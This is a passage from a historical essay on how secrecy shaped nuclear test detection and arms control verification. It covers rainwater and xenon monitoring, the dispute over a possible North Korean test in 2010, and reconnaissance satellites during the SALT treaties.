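Doyle Northrup, a leading official in the programme, wrote a detailed secret account in 1962, and a shorter version appeared in the CIA's classified journal in 1966. The first full public history came out only in 1995, after two anthropologists pieced the story together from declassified records. The Truman Library withdrew papers it had already opened, including the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949), which had informed Truman's decision to announce the test. The copy now available has passages removed. In 2008 the CIA refused much of a request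 for its records on the test. The National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) added to the public record 70 years after the explosion.

The Naval Research Laboratory had a cheaper way to collect debris. Rain washes radioactive dust out of the air, so the laboratory collected rainwater from aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska. Its chemists concentrated the dust by adding aluminium sulphate, which waterworks use to settle silt. The Kodiak samples were strong enough that the chemists could separate a little plutonium, which showed what kind of bomb the Soviet Union had built. That finding stayed Top Secret for more than a dozen years.

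Three of the laboratory's scientists, Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, told this story in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, published in *Physics Today* in 1996. They recall that officials classified an early report on the rainwater method so highly that Lockhart and Blifford, who wrote it, lacked the clearance to read it. Several physicists kept detectors at home for security, including the editor of *The Physical Review*, who had one in his backyard. The Navy passed all its technical information to the Air Force but received little in return. The two services were also competing for money, with the Navy seeking $80,000 for a rainwater network and the Air Force $32 million to fly filters on bombers. Both methods worked in 1949, but very few people knew enough about both to judge whether the Air Force's was worth 400 times as much.

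On 20 September 1949, after the Air Force's experts had concluded that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, a CIA office repeated its estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. Burr attributes the error to the office's lack of involvement in scientific intelligence, so secrecy may not have been the main cause.

### Sweden's published measurements

Sweden also ran a network of air filters, but its defence research institute let scientists publish much of what they found. The network twice detected unusual debris from shallow Soviet underground tests, in December 1966 and March 1971. The journal *Health Physics* published an analysis of the 1966 debris in 1968, and the institute issued a report on the 1971 test, which Soviet engineers had carried out to study whether nuclear explosions could divert a river. Both samples contained far more barium-140 relative to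 other radionuclides than usual, an observation that became important in 2010. Rock falling back to the ground had swept most of the debris out of the air, but xenon gas had escaped and then decayed into barium.

In 2003, Swedish scientists published the design of SAUNA, an automatic instrument for measuring radioactive xenon. After North Korea's first announced nuclear test in October 2006, they flew one to South Korea and detected radioactive xenon. Other scientists found traces in Yellowknife, in northern Canada. Both groups published their results, which helped confirm that the small explosion had been nuclear. Sweden had no nuclear weapons, so it probably had less to protect than the United States, but its example shows that a defence institute could publish such measurements and continue monitoring.

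Open research on radionuclide monitoring remained a much smaller field than seismology. In its 1997 budget, the US Energy Department allotted $3.4 million to radionuclide systems and $11.6 million to seismic methods, according to the National Research Council. The Pentagon's plans for peer-reviewed outside research favored seismology even more, with $7.1 million for seismology and $1.7 million for all the other methods together. Secrecy was probably only one reason, because seismologists had more to study once the 1963 treaty had driven American and Soviet tests underground. The treaty also relied entirely on national technical means, including radionuclide sensors (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*), so it gave governments no reason to build shared systems.

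### How xenon gives an explosion away

Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through cracks in rock that trap most other debris. Monitoring stations look for four forms of it: xenon-135 (half-life 9.14 hours), xenon-133m (2.19 days), xenon-133 (5.24 days) and xenon-131m (11.8 days). The m marks a nucleus with extra energy. Nuclear reactors also release xenon, so finding one form is weak evidence of a nuclear test. Analysts therefore compare how many atoms of two forms decay per second, a measure called activity.

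A power reactor makes xenon continuously for months. The amounts of xenon-135 and xenon-133 level off once atoms decay as fast as new ones form. The two isotopes would then have roughly equal activities, except that xenon-135 also absorbs neutrons very readily and becomes another isotope. The activity ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 in an ordinary power reactor is therefore about 0.3 to 0.5, according to De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*.

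An explosion makes all its fission products at once. The fission of uranium-235 directly produces about 119 atoms of xenon-135 for each atom of xenon-133, and each atom of xenon-135 is 13.8 times as likely to decay in the next second. The activity ratio therefore starts at about 119 × 13.8, or 1,640. It then falls as the xenon-135 disappears:

R(t) = R₀ exp(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

R₀ is the starting ratio, t is the time since then, and each λ is ln 2 divided by a half-life. For xenon-135, λ₁ is 0.0758 per hour; for xenon-133, λ₂ is 0.0055. After 24 hours the exponent is −0.0703 × 24 = −1.69, so about 18 per cent of the starting ratio remains. A ratio of 1,640 would fall to about 300 in one day and 10 in three, still far above a reactor's. After five days it would be about 0.35, and the gas could be mistaken for a reactor's.

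The formula works only if the xenon has separated from the iodine that the explosion also makes. Iodine decays into xenon over hours and days, a process called ingrowth. In uranium fission, the decay of iodine and other elements eventually produces nearly 10,000 times as much xenon-133 as the fission does directly. Gas that stays with the iodine therefore has a much lower ratio. An analyst with a single measured ratio has to estimate both when the explosion happened and when the gas separated from the iodine.

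Medical isotope plants are harder to rule out than power reactors. They irradiate uranium for a short time and then dissolve it, which releases xenon before much xenon-133 and xenon-131m can build up, so the mixture can look like gas from an explosion. Analysts compare several isotope ratios and use weather records to check whether the air passed over a known plant, but a strong source nearby could still hide a weak signal. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* warned that a plant planned for Busan, in South Korea, would probably have masked the xenon from North Korea's 2013 test.

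### Sharing data among governments

Governments learned to share test-ban data through seismology. In 1976, after a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic records. The group, whose members came from both sides of the Cold War, ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, national centres mostly exchanged measurements such as wave arrival times. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged many of the recordings themselves. In the third, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a centre near Washington. ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had started Vela, paid for much of that centre's development as a prototype of the treaty's International Data Centre.

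When negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could adopt a data system that scientists from many countries had already tried. Radionuclide monitoring was added to this system during the negotiations. Experts from six US organisations contributed a review of the radioactive materials that a nuclear test would release. One of these organisations was AFTAC, whose predecessor had run the secret flights of 1949. De Geer later cited the review.

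The International Monitoring System (IMS) is designed to have 80 stations that collect radioactive particles, 40 of which will also measure xenon. On 1 September 2011, 64 particle stations and 27 xenon stations were operating. A particle station normally draws air through a filter for a day, waits a day for natural radioactivity to decay, then measures the filter for another day. If the measurement shows at least two radionuclides that suggest a nuclear test, at least one of them from fission, two outside laboratories normally measure the sample again.

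The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network from Vienna, though the treaty has never entered into force. Governments that have signed the treaty can get both the raw data and the data centre's analyses through secure accounts. CTBTO also trains and equips national data centres in countries that lack the means to use the data. It leaves verification to the governments, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Unlike in 1949, a government can now check another's accusation against the same measurements.

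The public has no general right to the data, although a country that hosts a station may release that station's records. Researchers can apply for access through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, and CTBTO's *vDec* lists the current conditions. Access is free but usually limited to organisations, which must sign a confidentiality contract for an approved project. At most three named people may request data, and they must give their nationality. They may publish their findings, but they may not publish the raw data or pass it on.

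CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), which sets these conditions, also requires researchers to submit an advance copy of every publication. They may publish if the organisation does not object within five working days. This light form of prepublication review matters less than the limits on purpose. Researchers do not receive the bulletins in which the data centre has applied its tests for separating natural events from possible explosions, and the policy excludes analyses for specific verification cases. The system is therefore much more useful for improving a method than for investigating a suspected test. Readers who doubt a published result also need their own contract to recalculate it.

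### The claim of a secret test in 2010

On 12 May 2010, North Korea's official newspaper reported that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on the "Day of the Sun", a holiday that falls on 15 April. Over the following days, four stations in neighbouring countries picked up unusual radionuclides:

| Station | Operator | Detected, May 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geojin, South Korea | South Korean government | Xenon-133 and xenon-135 |
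| Takasaki, Japan | IMS | Xenon-133 |
| Okinawa, Japan | IMS | Barium-140 and lanthanum-140 |
| Ussuriysk, Russia | IMS | Lanthanum-140 |

Lars-Erik De Geer, of the Swedish defence research institute, was among the experts who saw the IMS data. He recalled in Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* that everyone's conclusion was, "Hell, we cannot explain them." He spent a year on the problem and published his answer in *Science & Global Security*, with a table of the measurements that others could use.

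De Geer's best evidence was barium-140, which forms from xenon-140. That xenon has a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so it must have escaped from the nuclear fuel almost immediately. A reactor accident could also release barium, but it would release iodine too, and the stations found none. De Geer concluded that an explosion had forced gas out through rock, which had filtered out the iodine. The Swedish filters had caught a less extreme case of this in 1966 and 1971.

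De Geer dated the explosion from the lanthanum, which forms as the barium decays. The ratio of lanthanum to barium in the first Okinawa sample pointed to about 06:00 Universal Time on 11 May, and he put the possible range at 10 to 11 May. The result depended on a correction for gamma rays that hit the detector at the same moment. Without it, the start of the range would have moved more than three days later. De Geer published the correction, so other specialists could check it.

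The xenon at Geojin was much harder to interpret. South Korea had not published its measurements, and De Geer knew of them through Kim Seon-dong, a member of parliament who had given two figures to the press. These figures implied a ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 of about 4.1. If the gas had been free of iodine since 06:00 on 11 May, its ratio at that time would have been around 260, far too high for a power reactor. De Geer had to infer the sampling times from a time Kim had mentioned, and he estimated the measurement errors from his experience with similar instruments.

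Kim had not mentioned xenon-133m. De Geer took this to mean that the amount was below the instrument's limit, which would put the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 under about 0.08. His calculations for a single explosion gave a ratio of 0.20 with uranium and 0.65 with plutonium. To explain the difference, he proposed that North Korea had also carried out a test in the same chamber around 15 April, leaving old xenon-133 behind. The best fit had 45 times as much old xenon-133 as new.

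This second test made many readers doubt the whole claim. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst, called the scenario "extraordinarily artificial" in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015). He also noted that several radiochemists had agreed with the paper, though one of them thought a single explosion fitted better. The weakest part of De Geer's argument thus rested on a politician not having mentioned a figure. If South Korea had released the full measurement, specialists could have checked whether the xenon-133m was really missing before trying to explain its absence.

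### The seismologists reply

No seismic network had reported an explosion on the dates De Geer proposed. He argued that an explosion equivalent to up to 50 tons of TNT could have gone undetected, or up to about 200 tons if the chamber was large enough to weaken the seismic waves fourfold. Schaff, Kim and Richards, three Columbia University seismologists, replied within months in the same journal. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions* (2012), they used records from MDJ, a station in north-eastern China whose data anyone can obtain.

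They compared MDJ's recordings of the 2006 and 2009 North Korean tests with its records for the five suspected days in 2010, measuring how well the two matched at each moment. A smaller explosion at the same place should produce waves of nearly the same shape, so this method can find signals too weak to see by eye. As a trial, they used the 2006 recording to search for the 2009 test, and the match showed a sharp peak at the time of that test. They found no such peak on the five days in 2010.

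Schaff and colleagues concluded that nobody had set off an explosion of more than about a ton, packed tightly in rock, near the test site on those days. Any explosion elsewhere in North Korea must have been below about magnitude 2 to escape detection. De Geer's 50 tons was an estimate of what a network could miss in routine monitoring. Searching for a known type of signal on known dates is much easier, and this search ruled out his original scenario. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, helped pay for this openly published rebuttal.

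Seismologists might have settled more with better access to data. State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site, reported that China and South Korea had some 100 seismic stations in the region, but that outside scientists had difficulty getting data from many of them. Paul Richards, one of the three, also explained why the claim needed checking: "There could be consequences to a false alarm—you could start a war."

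Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, used weather models to test whether the radionuclides could have come from North Korea or somewhere else. De Geer says that Wright found no alternative source. Wright later worked with De Geer on the 1979 flash, but he did this analysis in his own paper.

De Geer also revised his explanation, arguing in 2013 that antimony and tellurium, which decay into iodine and then xenon, could have become trapped in cooling rock. That would change the xenon ratios enough for one explosion to account for them. In his reply to Lewis in 38 North, he called the two-test scenario "my biggest mistake from a credibility point of view", though he still thought it had been reasonable at the time.

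### An event nine minutes after midnight

In 2015 the seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a tiny event near the test site at 00:08:45 Universal Time on 12 May 2010, nine minutes after the end of the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. They identified it as a nuclear explosion with a yield of about 2.9 tons. The records they used came from stations in China's Jilin Province, some only 80 kilometres from the site, and other scientists could not get them.

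The event's timing raised a new problem because, according to 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015), the press had reported North Korea's fusion announcement more than seven hours earlier. De Geer answered that a Reuters reporter had seen the announcement arrive at around midnight, but he conceded that this was the weakest part of his case. The 38 North article also found satellite images of the site inconclusive.

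Sean Ford and William Walter, of the Livermore laboratory, confirmed that the event was real by finding it in open data from a temporary network. But they calculated that IMS stations should have detected it too if Zhang and Wen's location and magnitude were correct. They also questioned whether it was nuclear, and pointed to a similar event in June 2010 that had left no radionuclides.

Richards and his colleagues then looked for other stations close to the border. "The question is what seismographic stations does one have access to," he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Nukes or quakes?*. They obtained records from another temporary network, which had operated in north-eastern China from 2004 to 2011, and made them public. In 2016, Kim, Richards and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* that the event was probably a small earthquake, 4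 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test.

Both teams compared P-waves with S-waves, a refined form of the test that Don Leet had proposed in 1962. Kim and colleagues used about 500 recordings to work out the dividing line between explosions and earthquakes, whereas Zhang and Wen had compared the event with two nuclear tests and three earthquakes. At frequencies between 6 and 12 hertz, the event fell on the earthquake side. No single network had good records of earthquakes, nuclear tests and the event. MDJ had the first two but not the event, while the newly released network had the event and the nuclear tests but no suitable earthquakes. The Chinese stations near the border might provide the missing records if their data were open. The publication record for Kim and colleagues shows that the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sponsored their work through its office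 for verification research.

The earthquake finding removed the seismic evidence for a test but did not explain the barium at Okinawa. De Geer had argued in 2015 that North Korea could have hidden a 100-ton explosion in a chamber of 3,000 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 18 metres across. With the 70-fold reduction that American scientists measured in the Sterling test, it would have looked like a 1.4-ton explosion, close to the limit of what Schaff and colleagues could detect. A small, well-hidden test therefore remains possible, but the only evidence for it is from radionuclides. Kim and colleagues note that an on-site inspection can resolve such disagreements, but the treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force, and North Korea has not signed it.

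## Reconnaissance satellites and the secrecy around them, 1960–1995

Any country with a seismograph or an air filter could look for signs of a Soviet nuclear test, but counting Soviet missiles required pictures from a good camera in orbit. For decades, the American experts who had such pictures worked in secret. American satellites became the main way to verify the strategic arms treaties of the 1970s. When the Senate approved the first of these treaties in 1972, by 88 votes to 2, the US government still refused to publicly acknowledge the satellites.

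### What the cameras could see

CORONA, a CIA-led programme, recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960, when an aircraft caught a capsule dropped by the satellite. The one-day mission produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 spy plane flights, as Richelson (2007) reports in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*.

The smallest details analysts could make out in CORONA's pictures were about 12 metres across at first and about 2 metres by the late 1960s. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, describes how CORONA searched large areas for new bases and a second satellite, GAMBIT, first launched in 1963, then took close-up pictures of selected ones. Analysts could use these close-ups to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. GAMBIT eventually showed details smaller than 60 centimetres.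 HEXAGON, which followed in 1971, covered as much ground as CORONA and showed details of 60 to 90 centimetres. From late 1976 the KH-11 sent its pictures down electronically, so analysts no longer had to wait for film.

A Soviet silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was five or six metres across. *The technology of verification*, the second chapter of Krass's 1985 SIPRI book, cites an industry handbook that put the resolution needed at 3 metres to detect a missile site and 1.5 metres to identify its general type. The first CORONA pictures were too coarse for either. But a missile base also needed roads, fences and large excavations, and it took many months to build, so analysts could follow the work from one mission to the next. By 1968 they were confident that CORONA would have shown any new ICBM complexes, so they reported that the Soviet Union had started none in the past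 year.

Submarines and bombers were harder to hide than missiles. A new missile submarine had to leave its building hall, and in port the hatches on its deck showed how many missiles it could carry. Heavy bombers needed long runways, which were limited in number.

The negotiators designed the treaties so that satellites could verify them. The 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, known with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as SALT I, limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could count fixed silos but not spare missiles stored in a large shed.

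| Limit | What photographs showed | What else analysts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-missile sites, two per country | Construction of a new site | Radar signals and test data, to recognise new types of interceptor |
| Silos and submarine launch tubes | Nearly everything | Little |
| Enlargement of silos by at most 10–15 per cent | Changes in width, by 1974 | Little |
| Missiles with several warheads | The launcher, but not the warheads | Data from flight tests and an agreed counting rule |
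| One new type of ICBM per country | Rough dimensions | Data from flight tests |

The last two limits come from SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. Its counting rule avoided the need to count the warheads inside a closed missile. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The United States might overcount, but the Soviet Union could gain nothing by hiding which missiles carried the extra warheads.

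Even the best pictures left other questions open. Analysts could count the Soviet bombers that NATO called Backfires, but photographs could not show whether the Soviet Union meant to use them against the United States. Croker (2012) sets out separate positions on the aircraft for six parts of the US government. Some American weapons specialists also thought the Soviet Union could turn its SA-5 anti-aircraft missile into an anti-missile system, but the CIA disagreed. That argument mostly ended in June 1970, during the SALT talks, when a Soviet official confirmed that such a conversion would mean replacing nearly every component.

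Cloud, winter darkness, camouflage and roofs also hid targets from the cameras. Planners expected that searching Soviet towns twice a year for mobile anti-missile launchers would require up to six HEXAGON missions a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $96 million.

### Secret pictures and more secret cameras

Eisenhower and Kennedy feared that if they acknowledged the satellites, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to attack them, as it had shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August, Eisenhower created a special clearance called TALENT-KEYHOLE for people who used the satellites' pictures. A Top Secret clearance was not enough, and five senior officials were personally responsible for approving each person in their organisations. In 1961 the government added a second system, BYEMAN, to protect the design of the satellites and cameras. Each satellite programme had its own BYEMAN compartment,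 so clearance for CORONA did not automatically give access to GAMBIT. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which the Kennedy administration set up that year to manage the programmes, was also secret.

In March 1962 the Pentagon classified details of all military space programmes as Secret or higher. Secrecy about spy satellites alone would have made it clear which programmes involved them. Officials justified the rule with the proverb that "at night all cats are grey".

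These restrictions hindered the people who did the monitoring. In January 1962 the senior Defense Department representative at the national centre for interpreting photographs complained about the secrecy around a new CORONA camera. Interpreters elsewhere, including those at Strategic Air Command, would have to work with its pictures but could not learn how it worked. He thought that national security had "already suffered materially" for the sake of a very questionable rule.

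Compartmentalization also seems to have made negotiators overconfident. NRO officers following the SALT preparations found that other agencies were speaking for them and promising too much from the satellites. One wrote that the NRO's representative had to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". The early official estimates of test detection had not erred in this direction, but in both cases few people knew enough to correct the error.

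The United States limited what it told its allies about its reconnaissance satellites. Britain received CORONA pictures, but in January 1963 the Americans had still not told the British about LANYARD, a new satellite whose first launch was planned for the following month. In 1964 the director of the CIA blocked a briefing for NATO's council and offered to speak to the heads of government himself.

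The secret community was nevertheless large. *The US Spy Satellite Industry*, an article reposted on a defence forum, describes how partnerships between Lockheed and Stanford, and between Kodak and the Rochester Institute of Technology, trained people for the programme. The government could still recruit talent, but secrecy limited who could criticise the results. RAND's *USSR Countermeasures to SALT Verification*, which the NRO released in 2025, carries a notice that it had not gone through RAND's usual editorial and peer review because of the material in it. Outside critics are especially useful in studying how a rival might cheat, as the argument over decoupling had shown.

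At least two officials proposed more open arrangements, but neither proposal was adopted. In 1964 the deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested an international organisation to store, and perhaps interpret, satellite photographs from both superpowers. In 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an unclassified satellite solely for verifying treaties. If a secret satellite detected a violation, the United States could use the open one to make its case.

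### National technical means

The 1972 treaties relied on "national technical means of verification", meaning the monitoring systems each state owns and runs. The treaties define many less important terms but not this one. Krass explains why in "Technology and politics", the fourth chapter of his SIPRI book. American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems with the Soviet Union, and a partial list might have left the omitted systems unprotected. The two sides also disagreed about American listening posts in third countries, which the Soviet Union would not accept as legitimate and the United States insisted that any definition include.

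The Soviet Union at first condemned satellite photography as espionage, then dropped its objection in 1963 without explanation. By then it had reconnaissance satellites of its own. Krass thinks American silence probably helped, because Soviet officials who favoured satellites did not have to answer public boasts about pictures of their territory.

Article XII of the ABM Treaty allows each country to use its national technical means of verification in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", and bars the other from interfering with means used that way. It also bars deliberate concealment that impedes verification, but does not require either country to change its current construction practices. A country that already built submarines under a roof could therefore continue to do so, but it could not put a new roof over its silos to hide them.

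The clauses protected the satellites, but nobody knew exactly how far that protection extended. American negotiators had planned to read a statement into the record that current monitoring practices could continue, and the Soviet side had agreed to stay silent. In February 1972 the Soviet side changed its mind, and the American agencies could not agree on how to respond. An NRO officer worried that without the statement, the Soviet Union might later challenge the satellites or the foreign listening posts.

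During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to the ground. American listening posts and satellites intercepted these signals to work out properties such as a missile's throw-weight, the load it can carry. According to Krass, the Soviet Union learned through espionage in the mid-1970s how good the American satellites were at this, and began encrypting the signals. The Soviet response is a strong example of why agencies keep their methods secret.

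SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, so the United States had to say which data it needed in order to complain. When it raised the matter in the joint commission that handled such disputes, Soviet officials reportedly asked which data those were, and the Americans would not tell them because the answer would have exposed American techniques. This made the rule difficult to enforce. Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, calls the compromise a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

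The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* claimed that the Soviet Union had encrypted more than 90 per cent of the test data from its SS-X-25 missile to hide that it was a second new type, and so a violation of SALT. Krass doubted this was the motive, since such obvious encryption would be a clumsy way to hide a violation. Neither could establish much about the missile without the data.

### The admission of 1978

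President Johnson had talked about satellite reconnaissance in 1967, and newspapers regularly wrote about it, but in the early 1970s it was still officially secret. In June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended admitting it to make the government's assurances about SALT I believable. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, refused. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) traces the argument through further reviews in 1974, 1976 and 1977. William Colby, who ran the CIA in 1974, pointed out that an official questioned in public about verification had to either break secrecy rules or seem evasive.

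The Carter administration changed the policy of secrecy because the Senate would soon debate SALT II. On 1 October 1978, President Carter said in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center that the United States photographed other countries from satellites.

| Date | What the government admitted or released |
| --- | --- |
| October 1978 | That it operated photographic reconnaissance satellites |
| June 1987 | That some satellites returned pictures almost immediately |
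| September 1992 | That the NRO existed |
| February 1995 | More than 860,000 early satellite images, mostly from CORONA |
| September 1996 | That satellites also intercepted signals |

The foreign protests that opponents had predicted did not follow, but the speech did little to help SALT II. The CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* noted that the public remained sceptical about verification, as the agency had expected. A paper in the NRO's files had similarly argued that the admission would persuade nobody because everyone concerned already knew or assumed that the satellites existed.

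The NRO was right about that, but its argument was also a reason to release more, because people who doubted that the United States could count Soviet silos needed to see how well a silo showed up in a picture. An interagency group studied releasing selected images, and the U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings reported in June 1980 that observers had expected some to appear during the SALT II debate. None did, which Krass blamed on resistance in the intelligence agencies. By then the Soviet Union had seen more than the American public, because William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, had sold it the KH-11 manual.

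### SALT II and the posts in Iran

Early in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran that had tracked Soviet missile tests from early in the flight. Similar stations in Turkey could not do this as well. Satellites could still count silos, so the loss mainly made it harder to verify limits on the properties of new missiles.

In April, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would take about a year to regain enough capability to verify SALT II adequately. The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, relayed reports that CIA director Stansfield Turner had put the time at five years. The estimates were compatible because Brown was referring to what the treaty required, while Turner was referring to replacing everything the posts had provided. Senators needed to know which measurements were missing and how precisely other systems could supply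 them to judge whether the difference mattered, but nearly all of that was secret.

Joseph Biden, a Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that verification would be the "cutting issue", according to Time's *The fate of SALT II may depend on "verification"*. Many of his colleagues looked to John Glenn, a former astronaut, for guidance. In Time's *Spies in the Sky*, Glenn complained that Brown played down the importance of telemetry while analysts called it "key". He considered a treaty reservation urging the Soviet Union not to encrypt telemetry.

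The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had access to the secret evidence, wrote a classified report and published a summary, *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1979), seven pages long in the CIA's copy. The day the summary appeared, the White House said in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) that the findings supported its view that SALT II was "adequately verifiable". But in that morning's New York Times, Mohr's *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (1979) quoted Senate sources as saying that the report praised American monitoring without drawing a firm conclusion about whether the treaty could be verified.

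*SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, a 1979 press report, quoted one observer as saying that the secret version presented information that "could be taken either way". Glenn had read it and was still undecided. Full access therefore did not settle whether verification was "adequate", because that depends on how large an undetected violation a country can tolerate. But people without access could not even see which facts the two sides were weighing differently.

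The Senate also depended on a narrow group of witnesses. On 25 September its Foreign Relations Committee held a closed hearing on Soviet compliance with SALT I. It heard from the current and former American members of the joint commission, accompanied by two CIA officials. These witnesses knew more about the subject than anyone else, but they were also assessing their own institutions. The committee asked for the transcript to be declassified and received a censored version three weeks later.

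Opponents of the treaty also used the secrecy. *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979), a senator's speech printed in Imprimis, accused the administration of hiding evidence of Soviet cheating. Listeners could not check the charge against the secret files, which the administration could not easily release in response.

Academics could do little to check officials' claims about the SALT II treaty, because no university had pictures of Soviet silos or recordings of missile tests. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) describes a mock Senate hearing on the treaty that 26 members of an Ohio arms control seminar staged in June 1979. The participants could debate only the text and what officials had said about it.

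The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to put the treaty aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It is impossible to say whether doubts about verification would have defeated the treaty. The lopsided vote of 1972, when the government admitted even less about its satellites, suggests that secrecy did not prevent approval when most senators trusted the president and wanted an agreement, though by 1979 fewer senators did.

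### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new radars for early warning of a missile attack only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards. A ring of such radars deep inside a country could guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Siberia.

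The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration called the radar an almost certain violation in January 1984 and a definite one the following year. Some senators wanted to go further. Symms (1985), in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, asked the administration to declare that Soviet anti-missile work as a whole amounted to preparing a defence of the entire country. The administration had so far called this only a "potential violation".

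Anyone who knew where the radar was and which way it faced could see that it was in the wrong place for early warning. Its purpose was harder to establish, because analysts normally learn what a radar does by recording its signals, and this one had never been switched on. The public knew the radar's location, but the Pentagon illustrated its booklets on Soviet forces with drawings rather than satellite photographs. In 1985, Krass mentioned a large Soviet radar, probably this one, but only to report one analyst's suggestion that it might help direct attacks on satellites.

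In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US House of Representatives visit the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk with their advisers and a journalist. They walked through the buildings and took photographs, which they could show to anyone. They thought the radar was probably meant for early warning and poorly suited to guiding interceptors. They also thought it did not yet violate the ABM Treaty, because it was years from completion. The Reagan administration replied that building it at that location was already a violation.

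The administration was right that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted this to his country's parliament in October 1989, and the Soviet Union took the radar down. The visitors also seem to have been right about its purpose. According to Soviet accounts published later, an early-warning radar at a legal site in the far north would have cost much more.

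The president's list of seven alleged violations in January 1984 included both this radar and the disputed Soviet nuclear tests. Outsiders had no records of their own on the radar's purpose, so allies and the public had to rely on American officials. The officials had good evidence this time, but the dispute over the tests had damaged their credibility. Publishing a photograph in 1983 would probably have helped the American case and revealed little to the Soviet Union, which already knew what its radar looked like and had a manual for the satellite.

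### Working out a secret camera

Krass used no classified information, so he estimated the satellites' resolution from physics. He started with the mirror of the Space Telescope, which was then being built for astronomers, and asked what it would show if pointed at the ground from 200 kilometres up.

Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, which blurs the image. The angle of the blur is about 1.22 W/D, where W is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the mirror. For green light of 500 nanometres and a mirror of 2.4 metres, the angle is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, which at a distance of 200 kilometres produces a blur of about 5 centimetres on the ground. Unsteady pointing adds about 1 centimetre, and turbulence in the air adds 5 to 10. Krass concluded that the best military satellites could probably distinguish details of 10 to 15 centimetres on a clear day. This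 was enough to tell one make of car from another, but not to read a licence plate, which some writers had claimed was possible.

Krass supported the estimate by comparing the Space Telescope with a satellite of about the same size, known publicly as Big Bird. This was HEXAGON, which the NRO declassified in 2011. Its main cameras had openings only about half a metre wide, and their resolution of 60 to 90 centimetres was at least four times coarser than Krass's figure. He had also assumed that the satellites of 1961 could resolve 1.5 to 3 metres, because officials said the satellites had spotted missile silos, but the true figure was several metres at best.

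Both errors made the satellites look better than they were. Krass could calculate the best possible performance from physics, but he could not know what the engineers had chosen to build, and HEXAGON's engineers had given up detail to cover more ground. The KH-11 may have come closer to his estimate, but its resolution is still secret. His main conclusions still hold, because a resolution of 90 centimetres is ample for counting silos six metres wide. An outsider could therefore judge fairly well which limits the satellites could verify, but could not confirm that the Soviet Union had kept to them.

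Outsiders could not buy useful commercial satellite images until the later 1980s. The images that President Clinton released in 1995 end in May 1972, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, so none were taken while those agreements were in force.

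## Commercial satellite images and analysts outside government

France launched SPOT-1 in 1986 and sold its images to anyone who could pay. They showed details down to about 10 metres across, which is enough to find a harbour or a main road. Finding a missile site takes a resolution of about 3 metres. Commercial satellites can now show finer detail than that, and in 2021 analysts outside the intelligence agencies used them to find hundreds of Chinese missile silos under construction.

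### How sharp images came on sale

Lecture slides by the physicist Igor Morić of Princeton University give most of the steps in this table.

| Date | Step | Smallest detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
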